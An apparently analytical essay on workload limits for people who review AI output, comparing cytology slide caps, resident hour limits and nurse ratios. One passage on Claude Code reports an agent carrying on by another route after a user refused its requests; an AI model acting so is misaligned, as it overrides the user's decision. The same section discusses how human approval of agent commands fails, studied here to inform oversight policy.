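Unlike baggage screeners, who look for threats that other people have packed, reviewers of AI output have to find mistakes in a recommendation that often looks reasonable. Their results vary widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked patient messages drafted by AI. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as badly with missing information as with false statements.

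*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had a much better result. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and the reviewers checked whether each case met a set of legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either the assistant alone or unassisted people. They still accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted reviewers got right, but the assistant's correct recommendations helped them more than the wrong ones hurt. The specific requirements may have helped, since a reviewer can check each one against the case file.

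Time pressure seems to make people rely on AI more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, 28 participants made judgements with AI advice, with and without a tight time limit. The researchers measured how far each person moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the advice less.

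The rise is modest, and greater reliance is harmful only when the advice is wrong. Research on baggage screening gives more direct evidence that haste reduces accuracy. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave people either five or ten seconds per image, with an automated aid on half of them, and they performed worse with five. But two time limits are too few to show where accuracy levels off, which a legislature would need to know before setting a minimum review time.

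The largest recent experiment involved Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands on a user's computer. Traditionally, it asked the user to approve many of these commands first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through each session, the testing firm replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

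A limit of 50 requests per session would have achieved little, although this seems to be good support for limiting how many requests one person handles. Even early in the session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers had blocked six of the 116 it let through, so adding a hurried human to the check would have made almost no difference, at least in this test.

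These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. Still, one would expect a drop of this size from people who have just approved 50 harmless requests in a row.

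### How often users say yes to AI agents

Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. As with the override rates that the benefits agency collects, a high approval rate can be reasonable when most requests are harmless. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, however, users reject 39% of them. Users therefore give the tool a good deal of scrutiny when it asks about something they care about and can judge. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than safety, since a user may turn down a safe plan because she wanted something else.

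Many users stop answering the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

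In 31 of the reports, the request did not include enough information for the user to decide whether to approve it. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not its code. No minimum review time would help, because the user needs to see what the script will do to her files. A limit on her workload would be useful only after the tool showed her this.

Counting requests can also misrepresent what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Refusing can therefore create more work, which is another reason to expect a high approval rate from busy reviewers.

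### What carries over to another task

For one task, an organisation can measure capacity reasonably well with a trial like the benefits agency's, as long as the test cases contain a realistic share of errors. But the result may become outdated even if the AI system stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on AI for long periods lose some of the skills they need to oversee it, so a catch rate measured in the first month may overstate how many errors reviewers catch a year later. They recommend that reviewers regularly do the task without AI.

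In most kinds of review, people probably tend to miss more when they hurry, when errors are rare and when they have been approving things for a long time. A legislature can use these findings to decide what to regulate, but not to choose a numerical limit. Airport screeners found about 86% of fictional threats, physicians caught a quarter to a third of errors in AI-drafted messages, and Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands. These tasks differ in training, motivation and how visible the errors are, so nobody could have predicted one rate from another.

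Even within one job, a measured limit may stop applying when the equipment changes. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*, describe how airports are replacing flat X-ray images with 3D scans that screeners can rotate and enlarge. The new scans change how long each bag takes and what screeners do in that time, so the 20-minute studies above may not apply. The 20-minute limit seems to have come from laboratory tasks quite unlike baggage screening, and researchers had to test it on screeners at work to learn that it was fairly cautious.

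## Does a number survive a change in technology? The cytology slide limit

The closest legal precedent for a cap on AI review comes from cancer screening. Since 1992, US rules have limited each person to examining 100 cell slides in 24 hours. Laboratories have since changed how they prepare slides, bought machines that choose which parts of a slide people look at, and begun to replace microscopes with images that AI selects. The limit is still 100, but some slides no longer count as exactly one toward it.

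Most of these slides come from Pap tests, in which a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix. A screener (formally a cytotechnologist) searches thousands of cells for any that are cancerous or could become so, and passes suspicious slides to a pathologist. The great majority of slides are normal, so the work resembles checking a fairly accurate AI system. In both jobs, problems are rare, and a careless check that finds nothing looks the same as a careful one.

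### The "Pap mills"

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories then paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per slide in an eight-hour day. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988. The statute left the daily limit to the health department, which set it at 100 slides in rules it published in February 1992 (CDC, *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure*, 2013).

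The department had little evidence for 100. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes the number to expert consensus. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that officials settled on the original numbers "without any scientific backing". Moriarty still thinks workload limits are one of the main reasons screening has improved since 1988. She may be right, but laboratories also began rechecking old slides and tracking abnormal results more carefully, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the limit.

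### How the rule works

The current text is section 493.1274(d) of title 42 of the federal regulations, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*. Each person may examine an absolute maximum of 100 slides in any 24 hours, however many laboratories she works for, and she must spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours.

Below that ceiling, a technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, sets a personal limit for each screener based on two checks of her work. Someone else re-examines at least 10% of the laboratory's negative cases, including some from higher-risk patients, before the results go out. The supervisor also reads the slides that the screener flagged as abnormal and compares the two readings. The supervisor must reassess each screener's limit at least every six months and adjust it when necessary.

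For a shorter day, the ceiling shrinks in proportion:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

A screener who spends four hours at the microscope may examine 50 slides, and one who works an eight-hour shift with an hour of breaks may examine 87. The formula turns the daily cap into a minimum average time of 4.8 minutes per slide, however few slides there are. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, gave Paxton the extreme example of a laboratory that handles one slide a year and would break the limit if it finished that slide in four minutes. Because the 4.8 minutes is an average, a screener can spend less time on easy slides and more on hard ones, which a four-minute minimum for every claim at the benefits agency would not allow.

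The laboratory must record how many slides each person examines in each 24-hour period and how long they spend on them. It must also keep documents that show each person's individual limit, and it must not use the ceiling as a performance target.

The rule is well designed on paper because it combines a number with a duty to measure each person, but the personal limits seem to have added little in practice. Bredt estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum of 100 slides. This is one inspector's guess, but it suggests that most supervisors treated the maximum as the default.

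### When the machine chooses where to look

In 1992 every Pap slide was a smear, often with blood or mucus over the cells. By 2010 well over 90% of US tests used a liquid method, which leaves a thin, even layer of cells in a circle covering less than half the slide. Machines to pick out suspicious cells were also being developed. In 1999 a federal working group suggested that no single number could suit all this technology. The health department kept the 100-slide limit for manual work and, in 2003, moved the limits for machines into product labels. The manufacturer of a semi-automated device would state a maximum workload in its instructions, and laboratories would have to follow them.

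The FDA approved the first such device that year, the ThinPrep Imaging System from the US company Hologic. It selects 22 small areas of each slide, called fields of view. The screener examines the whole slide only if she sees something abnormal in these fields, and otherwise reports it as negative. A rival device from BD, the FocalPoint GS, followed in 2008. It selects 10 fields. Hologic's label allowed 200 slides a day and BD's allowed 170.

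Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, explained for the FDA how those figures were calculated. During each clinical trial, researchers recorded the number of slides and hours per day. They discarded days of less than four hours and data from screeners whose accuracy had dropped. They then took an hourly rate at the 85th to 90th percentile and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks. Faison considers this acceptable for an upper limit but not for a daily workload. Even as an upper limit it is generous, because it assumes that a screener can keep up one of the fastest paces in the trial for eight hours without a rest.

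The labels also had laboratories count every slide once, even if the screener examined all of it. That was correct only if she didn't examine a larger share of slides in full than the trial participants had, which was 22% for Hologic's device and 31% for BD's. Faison estimates that looking at the fields takes about 1.35 minutes, and that looking at the fields and then the whole slide takes about 6.15. If half of a screener's 200 slides needed a full examination, she would have twelve and a half hours of work but still be within the limit when each slide was counted once. The potential overload was greatest at laboratories with the most abnormal slides.

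### Half a slide

Federal inspectors and those from the College of American Pathologists were counting differently, and in July 2010 the FDA published a single method. Gutierrez gives the minutes that it implies:

| How the screener examines the slide | Counts as | Implied time |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

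The total may not exceed 100 in an eight-hour day. Suppose a screener examines 140 slides by selected fields alone and 20 by both methods. The 140 count as 70 and the 20 as 30, so she has reached the limit of 100. At the implied rates, the first group takes 336 minutes and the second 144, for a total of 480 minutes, or eight hours.

The new method was stricter than the old labels. At the 22% rate of full examination in Hologic's trial, it lowered the maximum number of slides a screener could examine from 200 to about 139. Faison's estimates supported weights of about 0.3 and 1.3, but the FDA chose 0.5 and 1.5, which it considered simpler and safer.

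Faison's estimates are weakly supported, though, because the trials did not record how long each slide took. Faison assumed 4.8 minutes for a full examination, which is 480 minutes divided by the legal limit of 100 slides, and derived the other times from that figure. The counting rule for machines that did not exist in 1992 therefore still depends on the limit of 100 that experts chose that year.

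Under this method, a suspicious slide also uses three times as much of the day's allowance as a clear one. Bredt reported that some people in the field think this penalises screeners for finding abnormalities. The extra weight is a fair measure of effort, because a full examination takes longer. But a screener can reach 200 slides only if she examines none of them in full, so a manager who wants 200 has a reason to discourage full examinations. The benefits employee who can approve with a click but must write a paragraph to refuse has a similar reason to approve.

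### Whether 100 is too high

Screeners' professional bodies have argued since 2011 that even the stricter count allows too many slides. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that screeners spend no more than seven hours a day on Pap tests and that a laboratory average no more than 70 slides a day per screener, using the FDA's counting method. That allows six minutes per counted slide instead of 4.8. The task force called the legal limit "extremely high" in its recommendations, which appeared in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists. It also wanted screeners to examine in full at least 15% of machine-assisted slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher, because people under pressure tend to skip that step.

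CAP Today cites an experiment in which the average workload of screeners using Hologic's imager rose from 87 to 118 slides a day. The share of slides they examined in full fell from 25.2% to 20.1%, and the share they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. By the FDA's counting method, the heavier workload comes to about 83 slides, so accuracy seems to have fallen at a workload well below the limit of 100. The evidence is weaker for high-grade abnormalities, the most serious findings, because reports of them fell only from 0.9% to 0.7%, which could easily be chance.

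In its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), the screeners' own society, ASCT, also called 100 too high for automated screening and suggested that 70 might be more appropriate. The consultant Gill told a federal advisory committee in *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012) that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that adjusting the numbers would not be enough. The College of American Pathologists accepted that the limits might be too high for the average screener but wanted more research first.

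The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then arranged a timing study of 102 screeners, and Gutierrez presented an analysis of it in 2016. For slides that screeners examined only in full, the median times were close to the 4.8 minutes that a limit of 100 implies, which gives the 1992 guess some support. But half of those slides took longer, and Gutierrez noted that using the 75th percentile, the time within which screeners finish three-quarters of the slides, could require changing the limit.

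Slides of this kind also made up only 3% to 6% of the total, because the imager normally selects some fields first, and they may not be typical of ordinary manual work. More importantly, the analysis compared times, and a screener's usual pace could be too fast to catch everything. Moriarty's approach makes more sense. She would decide what share of abnormal slides screeners should catch and then find the workload at which they catch it. If the goal is 95% and screeners reach it at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40.

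Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones. The imager would start each screener on the median times, update her weights from her work over the previous two to four weeks, and keep them within a set range. This would adapt quickly to new equipment, but if the weights depended on time alone, a screener who rushed would soon get a lighter weight per slide and therefore a higher limit. The regulation still has the single ceiling of 100 slides. On 31 March 2025 the health secretary terminated the advisory committee that had discussed cytology workloads since 1996, according to CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC) Recommendations Table* (2025).

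### New York's move from 80 to 100

States may set lower limits. California allows 80 slides a day, and its limit also covers slides from California that are examined elsewhere. New York's current standard also allows 80 gynecologic slides a day, or 100 slides in total if the rest come from other parts of the body. A laboratory director may raise the gynecologic limit to up to 96 for a screener with a good record.

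The August 2026 draft of the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) would raise the state's limit from 80 gynecologic slides to 100, the federal ceiling, and delete the exception for 96. It would keep the review of personal limits every six months, and the reviews every three months during a screener's first year with a semi-automated device. The draft also specifies eight hours "spent examining slides" instead of an eight-hour workday.

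The draft doesn't explain the change, which goes in the opposite direction from the professional recommendation of 70. A shortage of screeners may be one reason.

Other countries are stricter still. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. Countries organise screening differently, which may explain some of the variation, but the threefold gap between the United States and the United Kingdom is hard to explain if either limit came from good evidence about how many slides a person can screen.

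### When AI picks out the cells

Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System is the only AI system of its kind with US authorisation. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*, Hologic applied in August 2021 and the FDA granted the request on 31 January 2024. In April 2026, *Product code QYV*, a copy of FDA data, still listed no other device in the same class.

Genius photographs the whole slide, and a neural network chooses the cells that matter most. The screener sees a gallery of 30 images, with up to 30 more available, and can also browse the image of the whole slide. The AI doesn't rank the images, so she must look at all of them. If she is still unsure, she examines the glass slide under a microscope.

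The label, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), keeps the 2010 counting method. A case counts as half a slide if a screener reviews it only with the AI, and as one and a half if she also examines it in full on glass. She may therefore review up to 200 cases in a day of at least eight hours if none needs the microscope. In one of Hologic's examples, 180 cases reviewed with the AI alone and six reviewed with both methods count as 99 slides. The label also instructs the laboratory's supervisor to set each screener's own limit, and Hologic (2023) gives European laboratories the same instruction.

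A trial of 1,994 slides at four laboratories, described in FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, supports the limit of 200. With Genius, teams of one screener and one pathologist recognised 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers, compared with 74.0% using glass slides and microscopes. They also classified 5.2% of less serious slides as high-grade or cancer, up from 2.8%. The benefit varied between laboratories, and at one the share of abnormal slides of any grade that the teams caught fell from 93.2% to 87.7%.

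Hologic also timed the 12 screeners. Their median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster ones caught about as many abnormal slides as the slower ones. Hologic and the FDA took this as a sign that review time had little effect on accuracy. That is a weak basis for a workload limit, because the faster screeners may be more skilled, and the comparison doesn't show how speeding up would affect any one screener's accuracy. The screeners also weren't working on the trial full time, so the trial is poor evidence of how accurate they would be on their 200th case of the day. About 36% of the trial's reviews involved abnormal slides, far more than in ordinary work, where screeners may miss a larger share of them because they are rare.

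*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 500,000 Pap tests from the ordinary work of a large Dallas laboratory, before and after it adopted Genius. One of the researchers works for Hologic. The average screener went from 74.5 cases a day to 94.7, and two screeners went from fewer than 70 to more than 120. The share of tests with an abnormal result rose from about 4.9% to 6.4%. This is mildly reassuring, because careless screening would normally produce fewer abnormal results. But the researchers did not check the results against biopsies, so some of the increase could be false alarms.

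Even the fastest of these screeners, at about 122 cases a day, would use only 61 slides of her daily limit of 100 if she reviewed every case with AI alone. Under the label, the laboratory could have her review over 60% more cases, a workload that neither the trial nor the Dallas data covers. If New York also counts an AI case as half a slide, its draft would raise a screener's daily maximum there from 160 cases to 200.

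Genius has the same half-slide weight as the older imager, which is also odd. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, reviewers took 70.1 seconds per case with Genius and 138.0 seconds with the ThinPrep Imaging System. At 70 seconds each, 200 cases take less than four hours, but the rule requires at least eight. If reviewers are just as accurate at the faster pace, the weight is too strict and a quarter of a slide would be enough. But the half-slide weight may be protecting patients if reviewers are faster partly because a gallery of images encourages them to glance. A trial at several speeds, like the benefits agency's, could show which is true.

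The slide limit could become largely irrelevant if laboratories went further and let AI remove normal slides from the queue, so that nobody examined them. *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides* tested this approach. The AI classified 29,625 slides as negative, but human experts found abnormalities in 1.72% of them, or about 510 slides. Most of these abnormalities were mild or uncertain. A laboratory that relied on such a system could miss these abnormal slides even if every screener examined well under 100 slides a day.

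### A fixed number with a changing unit

The limit of 100 lasted because regulators changed what counted as a slide. A law on AI review could do the same. For example, a benefits claim that an employee checks against a short summary might count as half a claim, and one for which she opens the whole file might count as one. Each weight would need evidence, which is easier to gather in cytology than in most AI review. Pap slides resemble each other more than benefits claims do, and laboratories can often check a result against a later biopsy. The FDA also reviews each device before laboratories can use it, and it authorised a fixed version of the Genius algorithm that does not keep learning. Many other AI systems are released without such review, and their suppliers may update them several times a year, so the weights could be out of date before researchers finished measuring them.

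Product labels are a promising place for workload limits, since the manufacturer has trial data before its customers do. The FDA requires device makers to provide a workload figure, whereas the EU's AI Act does not require providers to state a minimum review time. But the manufacturer produces the evidence and gains from a high limit. In an early trade article, Linder presented the 200-slide limit alongside the claim that many users had doubled their output. In 2003 the FDA accepted a limit that made no allowance for breaks. A regulator that relies on labels therefore has to examine how the manufacturer arrived at its number.

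Supporters of process-based duties have more to worry about, because the personal limits come close to what they propose. Supervisors had a duty to measure each screener and lower her limit if necessary, and hardly any seem to have done so. Part of the reason may be that rechecks find too few errors to show whether a screener has become less accurate. Suppose a screener reads 10,000 slides in six months, and a colleague rechecks about 940 of the ones she called negative. If she was wrong about 0.5% of those, the recheck finds about five mistakes, and if she was wrong about 1%, it finds about nine. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so a supervisor would have little evidence to justify a lower limit. The regulation also doesn't set an error rate at which supervisors must lower the limit. In 2012 the advisory committee recommended standard criteria for personal limits, which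 would have helped. The benefits agency's plan includes such a criterion, because it cuts caseloads when the catch rate falls below 70%.

A general duty to give screeners enough time would have applied to the imagers from the day they arrived in 2003, whereas under the numerical limit laboratories spent seven years unsure how to count. A supervisor could not have defended a twelve-and-a-half-hour workload by pointing to a label. But most disputes would have been about less extreme workloads, on which specialists disagree. Bredt told Paxton that some laboratory directors think 100 slides is too many for anybody, while others think some screeners do better above 100 because they get into a rhythm. A laboratory accused of overworking its screeners could have found an expert witness from the second group.

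## Do workload limits improve outcomes? Evidence from hospitals

Nobody appears to have compared laboratories that follow the 100-slide limit with similar laboratories that have no limit, so it is hard to say how many missed cancers the limit has prevented. Hospitals provide better evidence because they record every death and some had a workload limit while others did not. Limits on trainee doctors' hours are meant to prevent mistakes caused by fatigue, and limits on patients per nurse those caused by overload. The strongest trials tested limits on hours, but the results are more encouraging for limits on patients per nurse.

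### Eighty hours a week

In March 1984, 18-year-old Libby Zion died in a Manhattan hospital in the care of tired trainee doctors, called residents in the United States. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* describes her death as the tipping point for reform. The most junior doctor was also looking after dozens of other patients that night, so overload may have mattered as much as fatigue. The reforms tightened supervision and limited hours, but not the number of patients per doctor. New York State began restricting residents' hours in 1989. In 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees residents' training across the country, set a national limit of 80 hours a week.

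The 80-hour limit is an average over four weeks, so a resident may work 100 hours in each of two weeks if she works 60 in each of the other two. Bertrand Bell, the physician whose committee proposed New York's rules, later explained that the figure came from a schedule that seemed reasonable, with residents working five ten-hour days a week and every fourth night. The days take up 50 of the week's 168 hours, and a quarter of the remaining 118 is about 30, which brings the total to 80. The figure was not based on research on errors. Other places chose different limits. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, New Zealand has had a 72-hour limit since 1985, and the European Union's 48-hour limit has covered trainee doctors since 2000.

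### Longer shifts within the same week

In 2011 the ACGME also barred first-year residents from working more than 16 hours in a row. Two large trials then tested whether relaxing the rules on individual shifts would harm patients. In both, researchers randomly assigned whole training programmes either to the standard rules or to flexible rules that set no limit on shift length and required no time off between shifts.

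The surgical trial, FIRST, covered 117 programmes in 2014 and 2015. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) reported that, among 138,691 patients, 9.1% of those under the flexible rules died or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 9.0% under the standard rules. After this result, the ACGME again let first-year residents work shifts of 24 to 28 hours from 2017. But Landrigan and colleagues (2020) point out that most first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room, so their tiredness may have little effect on surgical complications.

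The internal medicine trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 programmes in 2015 and 2016. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. It fell by 0.4 percentage points less in the flexible programmes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that flexible rules would pass if the data ruled out, with 95% confidence, a disadvantage of one percentage point or more. The upper limit was 0.93, so the rules passed, but they failed similar tests for readmissions within 30 days and for long stays. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a harm that most people would want to prevent, since 0.93 points would mean 93 extra deaths among 10,000 such patients.

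Neither trial tested the 80-hour limit, because both groups kept it, at least on paper (some residents under-report their hours). *Longer Work Shifts by Residents Don’t Raise Risk to Patients*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, explains that iCOMPARE allowed longer shifts only within the same weekly total. The flexible rules also hardly changed how much first-year residents in iCOMPARE slept. They averaged 6.85 hours a day in flexible programmes and 7.03 in standard ones, a difference of about 11 minutes. Because the trial barely changed how tired residents were, it provides little evidence about the effects of tiredness.

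Laboratory studies leave little doubt that losing sleep impairs people. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which staying awake for up to 30 hours lowered performance on a wide range of tests by 1.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to roughly the bottom 7%. The effect was smaller among residents than among other people. In a hospital, nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors also catch many of a tired resident's mistakes, so impairment that is obvious in a laboratory may hardly affect the number of deaths.

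Non-randomised studies are more favourable to short shifts but less reliable. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* (2025) combines 25 studies of deaths within 30 days. Shorter shifts were associated with 11% lower odds of death overall, but the two randomised trials among the 25 showed no significant effect. When the researchers left out eleven studies that covered more than five years, the benefit outside surgery disappeared. The improvements in the longer studies probably came from better medicine in general rather than from shorter shifts.

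### Shorter shifts with more patients

Landrigan's team counted mistakes instead of deaths. In their earlier trial at a single hospital, residents made 36% more serious errors when their schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more than when shifts were capped at 16 hours. The new trial, ROSTERS, tested the same change in six children's intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. Each unit used both schedules in random order, and the team collected eight months of data on each. Physicians followed the residents around the clock, for 72,102 hours in all, while nurses checked patients' charts. Other physicians then classified each suspected error without knowing which schedule the resident was on.

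On the shorter shifts, residents slept nearly four hours more per week but made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and periods, the error rate was 53% higher.

Workload probably explains why shorter shifts were linked to more errors. Under the new schedule, each resident looked after an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. The units would have needed about 31% more residents on duty to keep the old workload. Errors rose in three units, stayed about the same in two and fell sharply in one. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports that the units with the heaviest workloads beforehand did worst. When the researchers adjusted for patients per resident, the link between shorter shifts and more errors disappeared.

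That adjustment is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers randomised schedules, not workloads, and with only six units, one unusual hospital could change the adjusted result. The adjusted result is consistent with the earlier single-hospital trial, where shorter shifts reduced errors while workload stayed constant.

The benefits agency could make the same mistake. Its five reviewers each decide 84 claims in a seven-hour day, or one every five minutes. If a law limited reviewing to five hours a day to prevent fatigue, and the agency hired nobody, each reviewer would have about 3.6 minutes per claim, less than the four minutes a proper check takes. Landrigan's team notes that the ACGME's 2011 limits came without firm workload limits or money for extra staff. A law that limits reviewers' hours should therefore also limit their caseload, or it may make review worse.

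### California's nurse ratios

Any US hospital that takes part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, must have "adequate" numbers of nurses. This is a principles-based duty, and Bartmess (2021) notes in *Nurse staffing legislation* that "adequate" is open to interpretation unless state law is more specific. In 1999 California became the first state to require specific nurse-to-patient ratios. They took effect on 1 January 2004, according to National Nurses United's *State-mandated nurse staffing levels lead to lower patient mortality*. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, an article on state staffing laws, lists a maximum of two patients per nurse in critical care, four in the emergency department and five on medical and surgical wards.

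The state's proposed ratios mostly fell between what hospitals and unions had asked for. *Researchers examine nurse staffing and shortages* reports an estimate that the ratios would cost about $87 million a year, or 1.7% of nurses' wages at an average hospital. At the time, no data showed that mandatory ratios would help patients.

Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) compared California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, using a 2006 survey of 22,336 nurses. Nurses on California's medical and surgical wards had two fewer patients each. The researchers estimated that at California's ratios New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer deaths among surgical patients, and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer. But the study covered a single period after California's law took effect, so it could not show that the law caused the difference. Hospitals with more nurses may also have more money or better equipment.

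Two studies that followed hospitals over time found less benefit. Barbara Mark and colleagues (2013) compared changes in California with changes in other states. Staffing rose more in California. Fewer patients died from treatable complications at some of its hospitals, but infections from medical care increased at others. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) compared California hospitals that had to add nurses with hospitals that already met the ratios. The first group added nurses, but its patients became no safer relative to those in the second group.

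Both designs are better than comparing California before and after the law, because hospitals elsewhere were hiring more nurses too. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* reports that registered nurses' hours per patient on general wards rose by 22.9% across the United States between 2004 and 2011. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed much of that increase to California's law.

### Queensland's nurse ratios

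The best evidence that a ratio can save lives comes from Queensland, Australia. From July 2016, the state required medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that had no ratios, using records of 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from two years after it.

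The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% at the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% at the others, though the rise could be due to chance. Readmissions rose only at the hospitals without ratios, and stays shortened more at those with them. *RN4CAST Australia*, a presentation of the results by Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021), estimates that the ratios prevented 145 deaths, or about one for every 1,100 patients. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about A$70 million, according to QUT's *Minimum nurse-to-patient ratios policy saves lives and lowers costs*. These savings were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

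The comparison group rules out explanations that apply to the whole state, such as a mild flu season. The researchers also linked the benefit to staffing, since each one-patient reduction per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. But the government chose which hospitals received ratios, and *Greater nurse staffing may improve patient outcomes and reduce costs* (Wang and Guo, 2021) notes that those hospitals had sicker patients at the start. Something else may also have improved at those hospitals during the same two years. The staffing figures are uncertain too, because they come from surveys that 32% of nurses answered before the change and 27% after it, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough answers for a reliable estimate. The study supports a causal claim fairly well, though less firmly than a randomised trial would.

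*Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (2025), an English study of 626,313 admissions, found that each understaffed day in a patient's first five days was associated with an 8% higher risk of death. It counted a ward as understaffed whenever nursing time per patient fell below that ward's own average. Comparing each ward with itself removes lasting differences between hospitals, but it cannot identify a safe minimum, because even a very well-staffed ward falls below its own average on many days. Ball and Griffiths (2021), in *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, find that the wider research also rarely specifies how many nurses are enough.

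### Staffing committees

New York regulates hospital staffing mostly through a process. It is one of nine states that require hospitals to have staffing committees, according to Chartis' *Growing number of laws seek to address hospital staffing concerns*, and at least half of the members must be nurses who care for patients. Under New York's 2021 law, the committee draws up a yearly staffing plan for each unit, and the hospital files it with the state. If the committee cannot agree, the chief executive chooses a plan and explains the choice in writing. Washington has a similar system. One hospital's charter, posted on the Washington State Department of Health's website, requires the committee to keep minutes and a complaint log, and to make sure every unit publicly displays its staffing plan.

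Xinxin Han and colleagues compared the effects of such laws on staffing between 2003 and 2018. Wolters Kluwer's *How do state laws affect hospital nurse staffing* (2021) summarises the results:

| State law | States | Hospitals (approximate) | Effect on registered nurse staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ratios | 1 (California) | 425 | About one more hour per patient per day |
| Staffing committees | 7 | 1,000 | None |
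| Public reporting of staffing | 5 | 325 | None |

Han's team used about 3,400 hospitals in states with no such law as the comparison. The extra hour of nursing per patient per day under California's law is a substantial gain. A ward with six patients per nurse provides four hours per patient per day (24 ÷ 6), and one with five provides 4.8, so the law's effect was slightly larger than that of cutting a nurse's load from six patients to five.

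California is only one state, so something else that happened there may explain part of the increase. The study also measured staffing, not patients' health. The result for committees is harder to dismiss, because it covers about 1,000 hospitals in seven states. New York's law came too late for the study, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of it. In New Jersey, where hospitals must report their staffing publicly, de Cordova (2019) found that patients per nurse fell between 2008 and 2015. But staffing was improving nationally for at least part of that time, so this is weak evidence against Han's finding that public reporting had no effect.

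These results should worry supporters of process-based duties. The committees are weaker, though, than the benefits agency's plan, which cuts caseloads when reviewers catch too few errors. New York's law does not tie the staffing plan to any such result, and the chief executive can settle a disagreement by writing an explanation. A duty to plan probably achieves little if the law requires no specific action when the plan is inadequate.

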